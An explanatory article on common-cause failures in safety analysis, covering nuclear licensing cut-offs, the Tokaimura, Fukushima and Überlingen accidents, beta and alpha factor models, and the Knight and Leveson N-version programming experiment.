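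Scores can also be wrong when the barriers are independent. The NRC staff compared scoring with a more detailed calculation for an imaginary system of a tank, pipes and valves holding uranium solution, surrounded by a low wall called a dike. The dike would hold a leak in a shape that could not sustain a chain reaction, but if the dike leaked too, the solution could run into a pit and become critical. The equipment and the dike each scored -3. The dike was inspected every two years, so a leak in it would go undetected for a year on average, which scored 0 for duration. The total was -6, or one in a million per year.

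The detailed calculation gave 36 in a million per year, which is above the limit for "highly unlikely". It used failure data for six separate components, which together leaked 12 times as often as the single score of -3 implied, and it assumed that the dike failed three times as often. For an accident that began with an overflow, scoring gave too high a figure, 100 in a million per year compared with 15 from the calculation. The staff described the component data as highly uncertain too, with an error factor of ten, so the calculation was more detailed but not necessarily precise.

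### Cut-offs used by other regulators

Other regulators also use numerical cut-offs, but these apply to different events and have different consequences. The table includes the FAA and ONR limits described earlier.

| Limit | What it applies to | Consequence of being below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per year | An accident sequence at an American fuel plant | "Unlikely", which is enough for intermediate consequences |
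| 1 in 100,000 per year | An accident sequence at an American fuel plant | "Highly unlikely", which is enough for high consequences |
| 1 in a million per year | An external event at an American fuel plant | Not credible, so the operator needs no barriers against it |
| 1 in 10 million per year | A fault sequence at a high-hazard British nuclear site, in ONR's draft | The operator may usually omit it from design basis analysis |
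| 1 in a billion per flight hour | A catastrophic failure in a large American aircraft | Acceptable if no single failure can cause it |

The aircraft limit is numerically a thousand times smaller than the one for rare external events, but it applies per flight hour, so an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would reach three in a million per year at that limit. The British figure covers a whole sequence, including the failure of barriers, while the American figure of one in a million covers only the external event that starts a sequence. With foaming liquid, the storage tank's overflow frequency is 100 times the British cut-off. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would calculate a frequency exactly at the cut-off and might leave the overflow out of the analysis that could have revealed the mistake.

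The word "unlikely" can mislead in the same way. The NRC warns that it means something different in section 70.61 than in the double contingency principle. Under the Department of Energy's definition for double contingency, an event expected once in a 40-year plant lifetime can count as unlikely, although that is 250 times the frequency the NRC's guideline allows for an unlikely accident.

A regulator can also vary the limit with the severity of the accident. An NRC framework for reactors uses a curve that permits only very low consequences for frequent events and higher consequences for rarer ones.

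The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the term "practically eliminated" for accidents that could release large amounts of radioactive material, or release it too early for people nearby to be protected. Its design standard for nuclear power plants applies the term if the conditions are physically impossible, or if designers can consider them extremely unlikely "with a high level of confidence". The definition sets no numerical threshold, and a calculated frequency of one in ten million per year would not satisfy it if the calculation assumed without justification that the faults were independent.

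In the United States, Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, as the NRC quotes it, calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that reactor safety assessments focus on credible and realistic risks. Setting such a threshold for a chain of failures would require data on how often the failures occur together, as well as how often each occurs separately.

### Small frequencies can add up

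One objection to these limits is that they apply to each sequence separately. The NRC acknowledges that one plant's analysis may contain hundreds of sequences, and says each must therefore be quite unlikely. It derived the limit of one in 100,000 per year from a goal of less than one criticality accident in the whole industry every 100 years, to within a factor of ten. The two figures agree if the industry has about 1,000 relevant sequences, all at the limit.

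If each of nine plants had 300 such sequences, the industry would instead expect an accident about every 37 years. A single plant would have about an 11 per cent chance of one in 40 years, even though every sequence met the requirement. The NRC replies that it expects most sequences to be substantially below the limit where feasible. This would solve the problem, but the operator would have to add up the frequencies to confirm it. NRC staff said that plants never summed their risk scores, and that the analyses were meant to identify accidents and the barriers against them, not to estimate total risk. The staff considered this acceptable for compliance, although risk assessments for reactors do add the sequences together.

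Whether a sequence meets a frequency limit also depends on how finely the analyst divides the sequences. In the dike example, the leak sequence covered six components and had a calculated frequency of 36 in a million per year, which was too high to count as highly unlikely. Listing each component's leak separately would produce six sequences averaging six in a million per year, which is below the limit, but the plant would be no safer. The NRC's draft guidance partly addresses this by requiring analysts to specify whether an event is a leak from one particular container or from any container in a large store.

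Adding up the listed sequences still leaves out those that the operator has dismissed. In the 2010 comparison, NRC staff found that the analyses appeared to understate danger mainly by excluding plausible sequences. Such errors are hard to find because the summaries plants submit typically do not list all the excluded events, and reviewers examine only some processes in detail. NUREG-1520 asks reviewers visiting a plant to check a small sample of the sequences its operator has called not credible.

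### The Tokaimura accident

A fatal accident in Japan had already shown how serious such a mistake could be. On 30 September 1999, workers at a small plant in Tokaimura were preparing fuel for an experimental reactor and brought too much enriched uranium together, starting a chain reaction that continued intermittently for 20 hours. Three workers received high radiation doses and two died, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*.

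The plant's licensing review had found "no possibility" that malfunctions or other failures could lead to a criticality accident. In its review of the accident, the NRC said this conclusion was incorrect and had relied heavily on administrative controls, the procedures that people at the plant had to follow. People could make mistakes in following the procedures, so under NUREG-1520 these controls could not have supported a claim that the accident was not credible.

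There was also a plausible motive for breaking the rules. *Taking toll at Tokai Mura*, an early report on the accident in Nuclear Engineering International, blamed extraordinary lapses in safety procedures and mismanagement by JCO, "driven by a desire to cut costs". Because saving money is not intent to cause harm, an analyst using the no-motive test would have had to consider it as a possible motive.

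One can fairly argue that Tokaimura shows the danger of ignoring these conditions rather than a fault in them. But to apply them correctly, an analyst must anticipate the motive before anyone has acted on it. An analyst who works for the company may also find it hard to write that managers might cut corners to save money.

The mistaken judgement also affected what happened after the chain reaction began. Because the reviewers had ruled out a criticality accident, the authorities did not require a criticality alarm, and JCO did not install one. Japan's national plan for nuclear disasters did not include the plant. The NRC found that believing such an accident was not credible complicated the recovery, starting with confusion about whether a criticality had occurred.

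## Common-cause failure in equipment

One cause can disable several devices. Analysts add each shared cause they can identify to the fault tree as a separate event. For the rest, they include an allowance estimated from records of past failures. In a system with several copies of the same device, this allowance is often much larger than the probability of independent failures.

### How failures become linked

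A shared support system, such as a single power supply for the storage tank's three switches, is the easiest link to see on a drawing. One failure can also cause another. If two pumps share a load and one stops, the other has to carry the whole load and may overheat, even though nothing was wrong with it before.

Devices can also be exposed to the same heat, vibration, floodwater or foaming liquid in the tank. Or they may share a mistake in design or maintenance, as when a technician gives all three switches the same wrong setting.

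Support systems and knock-on failures usually belong in the fault tree. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's analysts, gives the example of relief valves whose shared power supply is missing from the plant model. In routine calculations, the general allowance for shared failures may cover a failure of that supply. If the supply has failed, the analyst should add it to the model to get an accurate result.

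The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan lost almost all its electricity because its backup power equipment was exposed to the same flood. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the station off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site, where the ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level. Afterwards only one of the station's 13 generators could supply power, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Two air-cooled generators survived the wave, but it flooded the switchgear that carried their power. The earthquake caused both the loss of the grid and the tsunami, so the initiating event was not independent of the barrier failures.

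Barriers can interfere with one another even when each is working. On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The barriers against a collision included air traffic control and TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet to descend. Moments later, TCAS told the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The passenger crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

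Either barrier alone would probably have kept the two planes apart. If the controller had said nothing, both crews would have followed TCAS, and without TCAS the cargo plane would have stayed level while the jet descended beneath it. An event tree that gives each barrier only a success branch and a failure branch cannot represent an instruction that is sensible in itself but defeats the other barrier. Maintenance had also taken the control centre's main telephone lines and a visual collision warning out of use that night. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

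### Causes, coupling factors and groups

To analyse these links, American analysts mostly follow NUREG/CR-5485, a guide that Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall wrote for the NRC in 1998.

The root cause is the basic reason a component failed. A coupling factor is something the components share that lets the same cause affect more than one of them. If a technician sets all three switches from a misprinted sheet, the misprint is the root cause and shared maintenance is the coupling factor. The company could check the sheet or have different people set the switches from separately prepared instructions. Separate instructions would also protect against errors that nobody has found.

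A common-cause group is a set of components, usually similar ones, that analysts consider likely to fail from the same cause. The American standard for reactor risk assessment requires analysts to consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance when they form these groups. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), there is no guidance on how to weigh these factors. NRC analysts generally put emergency generators of different makes in one group if they use the same reliability data for both. If the data differ, the analysts use separate groups, although the generators may still share surroundings and maintenance staff.

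Diverse equipment can also contain similar parts. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1998, the packing that seals pump shafts failed in both electric and steam-driven pumps. Having two kinds of drive did not protect the pumps against a fault in the packing.

### The correlation between two failures

A general formula gives the probability that two barriers both fail:

P(A and B) = pA pB + ρ√(pA(1-pA)pB(1-pB))

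Barriers A and B fail with probabilities pA and pB, and ρ (rho) is the correlation coefficient between their failures. If each barrier is scored 1 when it fails and 0 when it works, the average product of the scores is P(A and B), the probability that both fail. Subtracting pA pB gives the covariance, and dividing the covariance by the product of the scores' standard deviations, √(pA(1-pA)) and √(pB(1-pB)), gives ρ. Rearranging gives P(A and B) = pA pB + ρ√(pA(1-pA)pB(1-pB)).

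For two of the tank's switches, each with a failure probability of 0.01, the square root is 0.0099. Even a weak correlation then has a large effect:

| Correlation ρ | Probability that both switches fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | Same |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 6 times |
| 0.09 | 0.001 | 10 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times |

The foaming liquid corresponds to the row with ρ = 0.09, a correlation that would seem negligible in many fields.

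The coefficient is also hard to interpret when the barriers differ in reliability. Suppose A fails once in ten demands, B fails once in 1,000, and B fails only when A does. This dependence is the strongest possible at these failure rates, yet ρ is only about 0.09. The formula covers only pairs, and pairwise correlations do not determine how often three barriers fail together. For larger groups, analysts therefore use models that describe shared failures directly.

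### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that strike every component in its group. If Q is the total probability that a component fails on demand, and the beta factor β is the fraction of its failures that strike the whole group, then

Q = (1 - β)Q + βQ

The first term is the probability of an individual failure and the second is the probability of a shared one. A group of n components fails completely if all n have individual failures or if one shared failure occurs:

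P(all n fail) ≈ ((1 - β)Q)ⁿ + βQ

The formula is approximate because it double-counts the rare cases in which both happen. The number of components, n, appears only in the first term.

For the tank, Q is 0.01. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, the individual term for three switches is 0.0095³, or about 0.0000009. The shared term is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, almost 600 times as large. Multiplying the sum by 0.1 overfills a year gives an overflow frequency of 0.00005 per year, or about one in 20,000. This is roughly 500 times the original figure of one in 10 million and five times the NRC's guideline for "highly unlikely", although the score of -7 had placed the overflow far below that limit.

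Adding switches shows what the shared term does:

| Number of identical switches | Overflow frequency if independent | Overflow frequency with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 17,000 per year |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in 20,000 per year |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion per year | 1 in 20,000 per year |

If the switches fail independently, the fourth switch makes an overflow 100 times less frequent. With the beta factor, the fourth switch reduces the frequency by less than 0.2 per cent. A device that shares nothing with the switches and also fails once in 100 demands would reduce the frequency to about one in 2 million per year.

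The company could also test the switches more often. If each switch failed once in 500 demands instead of once in 100, and the beta factor stayed the same, the overflow frequency would be about one in 100,000 per year. More frequent tests would help only with faults that the tests can reveal.

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, includes a checklist for choosing a beta factor. Engineers score features such as physical separation, diversity, maintenance procedures, staff training and control of the environment. A better score gives a lower beta factor, from 10 per cent down to 1 per cent for sensors and from 5 to 0.5 per cent for the electronics that process their signals. These values apply to pairs, and the standard halves them when there are three devices and any one is enough, so three level switches would get between 0.5 and 5 per cent.

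The 5 per cent in the tank example is therefore at the pessimistic end. The beta factor would have to be just below 1 per cent for the overflow to count as highly unlikely. The result depends on evidence about how the company has separated, designed and maintained the switches.

### When a shared cause misses some components

A shared cause does not always disable the whole group. A technician might give two switches the wrong setting and then notice the mistake. The alpha-factor model allows for this by counting how many components fail in each event:

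αₖ = nₖ ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + ... + nₘ)

Here m is the number of components in the group, nₖ is the number of recorded events in which exactly k of them failed, and αₖ is those events as a fraction of all failure events. The alpha factors add up to 1.

Analysts then need Qₖ, the probability of an event that disables one particular set of k components and no others. If technicians test the components on different dates, the formula is

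Qₖ = αₖQ ÷ C(m-1, k-1)

where Q is again the total failure probability of one component. C(m-1, k-1) is the number of sets of k components that include a given component. In a group of three, each switch belongs to two pairs, so Q₂ = α₂Q/2. It belongs to only one set of one and one set of three, so Q₁ = α₁Q and Q₃ = α₃Q.

All three switches can fail separately, one can fail separately while a shared cause disables the other two, or one cause can disable all three. Since there are three ways to choose the separate switch,

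P(all three fail) ≈ Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃

Suppose 95 of 100 recorded failure events involved one switch, three involved two switches, and two involved all three. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. With Q = 0.01, the three terms are about 0.0000009, 0.0000043 and 0.0002. The overflow frequency is about one in 49,000 per year, less than half the beta-factor result but still above the limit for "highly unlikely".

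The multiple Greek letter model describes the same possibilities as a series of conditional probabilities. Beta is the probability that the cause of one component's failure also disables at least one other. Gamma is the probability that a cause which has reached a second component also reaches a third, and larger groups need further letters. In the example, beta is 5 per cent and gamma is 40 per cent, so

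Q₃ = βγQ = 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0002

The beta-factor model is the special case of the multiple Greek letter model in which gamma is 1. The NRC uses alpha factors in its own plant models because analysts can calculate them directly from event counts. Plant operators use either alpha factors or Greek letters, and usually get the Greek letters by converting alpha factors.

### Where the estimates come from

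Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* lists its sources as the event reports that plant operators must submit and industry databases of equipment failures. The current estimates, which Ma and Kvarfordt (2021), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, published for the NRC, use events from 2006 to 2020. Recent papers give these examples:

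| Equipment and failure | Group size | Share of failure events |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators failing to start | 2 | Both fail: 0.87% |
| Motor-driven pumps failing to start | 2 | Both fail: 1.07% |
| Diesel generators failing to keep running | 4 | Two fail: 0.71%; three fail: 0.46%; all four fail: 0.15% |

The figure for diesel generators failing to start comes from *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026). Each generator fails to start about 2.2 times in 1,000 attempts. Independent failures would keep both of a pair from starting about five times in a million attempts, and shared causes add about 19 in a million. Even with an alpha factor below 1 per cent, a double failure is about five times as likely as it would be if failures were independent.

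The four-generator figures also show that adding an identical component can help more than the beta-factor model suggests. The probability that one event disables three particular generators, with or without the fourth, is (α₃/3 + α₄)Q, or about 0.31 per cent of Q, while the probability that it disables all four is 0.15 per cent of Q. A fourth generator therefore halves the risk from single shared events, which is useful but a much smaller improvement than multiplying the generators' individual failure probabilities would predict.

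### Estimates for particular causes

Some causes are more likely than others to make several components fail together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes separate alpha factors for five groups of causes: component faults, design, environment, human action and "other". For two motor-driven pumps failing to start, the overall alpha factor is 1.07 per cent, compared with 1.52 per cent for design, 1.94 per cent for human action and 3.47 per cent for the environment.

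The industry wanted cause-based figures for judging actual failures. If a maintenance error has disabled one pump, an average that includes floods and design faults may misstate the chance that the other will fail. But the NRC generally advises against using these figures, except to test how much a result depends on its assumptions. The database's causes often do not match the deficiencies that inspectors find. An aging part, for example, may point to poor design or poor maintenance. The figures are also based on past failures, so a design flaw that would almost always disable both pumps might receive a low factor if it has rarely appeared in the records.

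Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, add that the database allows only one cause per failure. They cite a pump that failed after a steam leak made the room humid. Workers had not properly sealed the pump's control cabinet. The database would usually record humidity as the cause because it is the easiest to identify, although better maintenance might have prevented the failure.

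Wishart and colleagues also question how analysts treat extreme environmental stress, for which the alpha factor for a pair is 0.219, about ten times the average for all causes. Analysts include such events in an allowance for random failures after any initiating event. Wishart and colleagues argue that debris clogging a plant's water intake is not random, because it can cause both the shutdown and the equipment failures. They would model the failures as consequences of the initiating event, as analysts do for fires and floods. This approach would also suit the tsunami at Fukushima.

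### Failures across reactors

Some sites with two reactors can use one reactor's generators to supply the other. Analysts then need to know how often a shared cause disables generators at both. Some NRC models had applied the alpha factors for a single reactor to the whole site. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found only ten that affected similar components at two reactors.

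The staff concluded that the models probably overestimated the link between failures at different reactors, and that analysts should multiply the alpha factors for failures shared across reactors by 0.1 until better estimates are available. In the staff's example of four generators at two reactors, this reduces the probability of losing all four from 46 in a million to 4.6 in a million.

Six of the ten events involved strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water. Two reactors that draw from the same river or sea can receive the same debris. The staff therefore recommend a multiplier of 0.2 or more for some failures of strainers and battery chargers.

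The review could also have missed failures at different reactors that shared a cause. If the same cause made one pump fail at each of two reactors, neither reactor would have recorded a common-cause failure, since each lost only one pump. Idaho National Laboratory was due to complete a fuller study by the end of 2025, but Ma and colleagues still described it as under way in July 2026.

### Disputes over the data

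The clearest weakness of these estimates is that they rest on few events. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause events at American reactors fell from about 33 a year in 1997-2001 to about three a year in 2017-2020. Events that disabled a whole group fell from five a year to one every two years. The decline is good for safety but makes the parameters harder to estimate.

The estimate for two diesel generators failing to start rests on a single shared event in 2009, alongside about 145 independent failures. Analysts combine this record with a prior, an initial estimate based on other equipment. The prior counts as 0.469 of a double failure among about 22.9 events, so the result is

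α₂ = (0.469 + 1) ÷ (22.9 + 146.4) = 0.0087

The estimate would be about 0.28 per cent without the 2009 event and about 1.45 per cent with one more like it. The 2009 event also contributes to the prior, which uses events from 1997 to 2015.

Degonish shows that the test schedule matters too. If technicians test two generators on different dates and check the second whenever the first fails, they have two chances to find a shared failure, compared with one if they test both together. An analyst who assumes the failures came from simultaneous tests must count the 2009 event twice, which also raises the estimate to 1.45 per cent.

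One response to sparse data is to combine records from more plants. Several countries began exchanging data in 1994, and according to NEA's *ICDE Project Report* (2025), the project's current phase runs until December 2026. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) count twelve project reports on component types, including pumps, diesel generators and level-measurement equipment. Another response is to use more relevant priors. The next American update, planned for 2026, will use data from 2011 to 2025 and separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other equipment. Leaving out the allowance for common-cause failure would still leave the uncertainty, because it amounts to assuming a beta factor of zero.

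Analysts also have to use judgement when they record events. Idaho National Laboratory notes that many of its diesel generator events from 1980 to 2000 involved damaged or degraded machines that might still have worked. Analysts give such machines partial failure scores. In one event Degonish lists, one of a plant's five generators failed, and analysts scored each of the other four at 0.1. When they converted the event for a group of two generators, it counted as 0.046 of a double failure.

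Wishart and colleagues found cases where the record of a shared failure listed a different cause from the records of the individual failures. They also found two shared events and about 438 independent ones among failures with an unknown cause. They suspect this is because investigators examine multiple failures more closely, not because the causes are distributed differently. About a quarter of the cause-based estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning that a high estimate is more than 20 times the middle one. Wishart and colleagues would drop these estimates and ask experts for a value where analysts still need one. Those values would still depend on judgement, but more explicitly.

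An average allowance for common-cause failure may not fit a particular plant. An operator might ask for a lower one because it separates its generators, tests them on different dates and uses different maintenance crews. The NRC replies that many plants have taken these precautions for years, so the averages already reflect them. It allows a lower figure only in rare cases, where a plant's protection goes beyond normal practice.

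It also does not accept successful tests of the remaining equipment as proof that a failure was isolated. Suppose a technician finds one of the tank's three switches stuck and confirms that the other two work. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, the other two would escape a shared failure in 19 cases out of 20, so the result is unsurprising. But the same poor maintenance could have disabled all three, and an assessment of how dangerous the situation was has to include that possibility.

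## Separately written software that fails on the same inputs

Running a second copy of a program does not protect against design faults in the way that a second pump can protect against wear. Both copies contain the same faults, so both fail if they receive an input that triggers one.

British air traffic control had a failure of this kind on 28 August 2023. The system that processes flight plans received a route on which two waypoints, the named positions along an aircraft's path, had the same name. The software could not interpret the route and shut itself down. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. Staff had to process flight plans by hand, which was much slower, and the disruption affected hundreds of thousands of passengers. The backup would have helped if a computer had broken down. Multiplying the two systems' failure rates in a safety case might therefore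 have given a correct estimate of the risk that both computers would break down, but not of the risk that both systems would fail on the same flight plan.

A second copy of the same software can sometimes survive a fault that makes the first copy fail. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software slightly out of step. The second copy survived 82 per cent of the software failures, because many of the faults caused a failure only when the machine was in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. Running a second copy this way gives no protection when the input alone triggers the fault.

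### Several programs for one job

A program that fails on an input will fail on it again whenever it is in the same state. But nobody knows when such an input will arrive, so engineers can treat the failures as random and give the program a failure probability, which is the combined probability of all the inputs that make it fail.

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without discussing it. A computer runs all the versions on each input, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson described two early systems that used a pair of programs. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the two programs disconnected the system that controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the crew used backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg,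 a disagreement turned the signals red.

If versions fail independently, voting among them seems to offer very high reliability with relatively little testing. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 1,000 demands. At least two would then fail together on about three demands in a million. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that one program fails no more than once in 1,000. Demonstrating a rate of three in a million directly, at the same confidence, would take about 1.5 million. Some supporters also expected to save on testing and development, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

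### The experiment of 1986

Knight and Leveson suspected that programmers working separately would make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 versions of the same program.

The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checked 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size. The students all received the same specification and 15 worked examples, and were told not to discuss the project. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They used a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

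Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs.

The test of independence used the failure rate of each program, p₁ to p₂₇. If the programs failed independently, the probability that none failed on a given input would be

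P(none) = (1 - p₁) × (1 - p₂) × ... × (1 - p₂₇)

Adding up the ways in which exactly one program could fail gives P(one), and the remainder is the probability of a coincident failure, in which two or more programs fail on the same input:

P(two or more) = 1 - P(none) - P(one)

With the recorded failure rates, this predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs, but Knight and Leveson found 1,255. The standard deviation of the predicted count is about 11, so the result was roughly 100 standard deviations above the prediction. At least three programs failed on 704 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

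The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

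The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Earlier researchers had already used and corrected the specification, and Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults arose because it was unclear. They suggested that compilers and tests might catch ordinary slips more easily, so a disproportionate share of the faults left in a finished program would be ones that other people also make. If so, improving each version could do little to reduce the shared failures. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) raises the same doubt about the beta factor, which could increase as individual components become more reliable. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way.

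### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that it had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of a disciplined method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA study in which six teams wrote flight control software, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

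Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, which only decided which programs entered the experiment. The programs failed on average seven times in 10,000 runs, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. The UCLA programmers were also students. One participant in the 1986 experiment had more than ten years of professional experience, and his program failed on some of the same inputs as a program by a student with none.

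Counting the identical faults among the 82 does not measure how often programs fail together. Some of the coincident failures in 1986 came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. The published UCLA papers did not test for independence. A NASA study tested it with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected it.

Another dispute was about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that if most versions fail but give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and the system does not act on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that producing no result is still a failure. The answer depends on what the software controls. A railway can turn its signals red when programs disagree, but an aircraft that cannot fly without its control software has no equivalent safe state.

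The objection about size is harder to dismiss. The programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other applications. They also accepted that voting could help. Groups of three programs failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with about 700 times for a single program, a reduction by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in a million, so assuming independence in a safety case would have overstated the reduction as a factor of several hundred.

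### Why hard inputs link separate versions

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why such results should be expected. The difficulty of an input x, written d(x), is the proportion of programs that would fail on it, among all those that competent teams might write from one specification.

Now choose two programs at random, without letting the first choice affect the second. On a particular input, each fails with probability d(x), so

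P(both fail on x) = d(x) × d(x) = d(x)²

The two failures are independent as long as the input is fixed. In use, inputs vary, so the overall probability is the average of d(x)², weighted by how often each input arrives. Let m be the average difficulty, which is also the average failure probability of a single program. The variance measures how far difficulty spreads around that average:

variance = average of (d(x) - m)²

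Multiplying out the square gives d(x)² - 2m × d(x) + m². Since the average of d(x) is m, the middle term averages to -2m², and

variance = average of d(x)² - m²

Rearranging gives the result:

P(both fail) = m² + variance

If separately written versions fail with average probability m, multiplying the failure probabilities of two versions gives m² as the chance that both fail on the same input. The average chance is m² plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. Since a variance cannot be negative, two versions never do better on average than independence predicts, and they match it only if every input is equally difficult.

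A small case shows how much this matters. In each row below, the average program fails once in 1,000 inputs:

| How difficulty varies | Variance | Probability that two versions both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 0.1% of programs | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 1% of inputs each defeat 10% of programs; the rest defeat none | 0.000099 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% of inputs defeat every program; the rest defeat none | 0.000999 | 1 in 1,000 |

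In the middle row, hard inputs have the same effect as the foaming liquid in the storage tank. Once the first version has failed, the second fails one time in ten instead of one in 1,000. In the last row, the second version adds no protection. Littlewood credits an engineer named Hughes with a similar model for equipment, in which harsh conditions take the place of hard inputs.

Adding versions improves reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, with no input causing more than a tenth of them to fail. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion runs. Under their assumption about how difficulty varies across inputs, achieving that rate would take 17 versions.

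Extra versions can make failure more likely on some inputs. If 60 per cent of programs fail on an input, a single version fails with probability 0.6, a majority vote among three with probability 0.65, and a vote among five with probability 0.68. The probability rises because most programs fail on this input, and a larger vote is more likely to match what most programs do.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might have written, but an engineer has one particular pair. Those two programs may never fail on the same input, or they may fail on exactly the same inputs. Knowing that difficulty varies between inputs is enough to reject a claim that rests only on the use of separate teams, but it does not give a failure probability for the finished system.

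### Forcing the versions to differ

Teams that work separately can still choose the same approach. In forced diversity, the project manager tells them to vary their approaches, for example by using different programming languages, algorithms or testing methods. An input that is hard to handle with one approach may then be easy with another.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the mathematics to this case. Let a(x) be the difficulty of an input under method A and b(x) its difficulty under method B, with averages m_A and m_B. For one input, both versions fail with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

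P(both fail) = m_A × m_B + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and zero if there is neither tendency. If both teams use the same method, a(x) and b(x) are identical and the covariance is the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. With different methods, the covariance can be negative, so two versions could in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently.

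Reaching that point takes a great deal of diversity. Take the middle row of the table again, and suppose that each method has its own 1 per cent of hard inputs, on which 10 per cent of programs fail:

| Share of method A's hard inputs that are also hard for method B | Probability that both versions fail |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million, the same as independence |
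| None | 0 |

Halving the overlap only halves the number of joint failures, so they would still be 50 times as frequent as if the versions failed independently. Changing the programming language would help little if the geometry is the difficult part.

Anyone using the formula in a safety case also has to estimate the covariance. In Ghanem (2026), *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the covariance is between how hard it is to write something correctly and how hard it is to notice that it is wrong. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses a particular author's mistakes by the rate at which it misses mistakes planted independently of that author. A ratio above one means that the author and the checker share blind spots. The same comparison could test whether a separate review team adds protection, although it requires a set of known mistakes that resembles the unknown ones.

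Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software versions within each of its A320, A330 and A340 families, but that certification of the aircraft did not rely on them. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers, which are an important way of finding mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

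Boeing's concern points to errors in the specification, which separate programming cannot remove. If the specification gives the wrong level for the storage tank's alarm, every team that follows it will write a program that sounds the alarm at the wrong level, and voting between the programs will not catch the error. Measuring both height and weight can help, because the two programs then need partly different specifications. Littlewood and colleagues call this functional diversity. The programs may still share a wrong figure for the tank's capacity.

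### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Cost once limited experiments like this because each version needed a programmer. AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct code, can now produce a version from a written request. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the original missile specification, 15 worked examples and the number-comparison function that the students had used, but suggested no algorithms.

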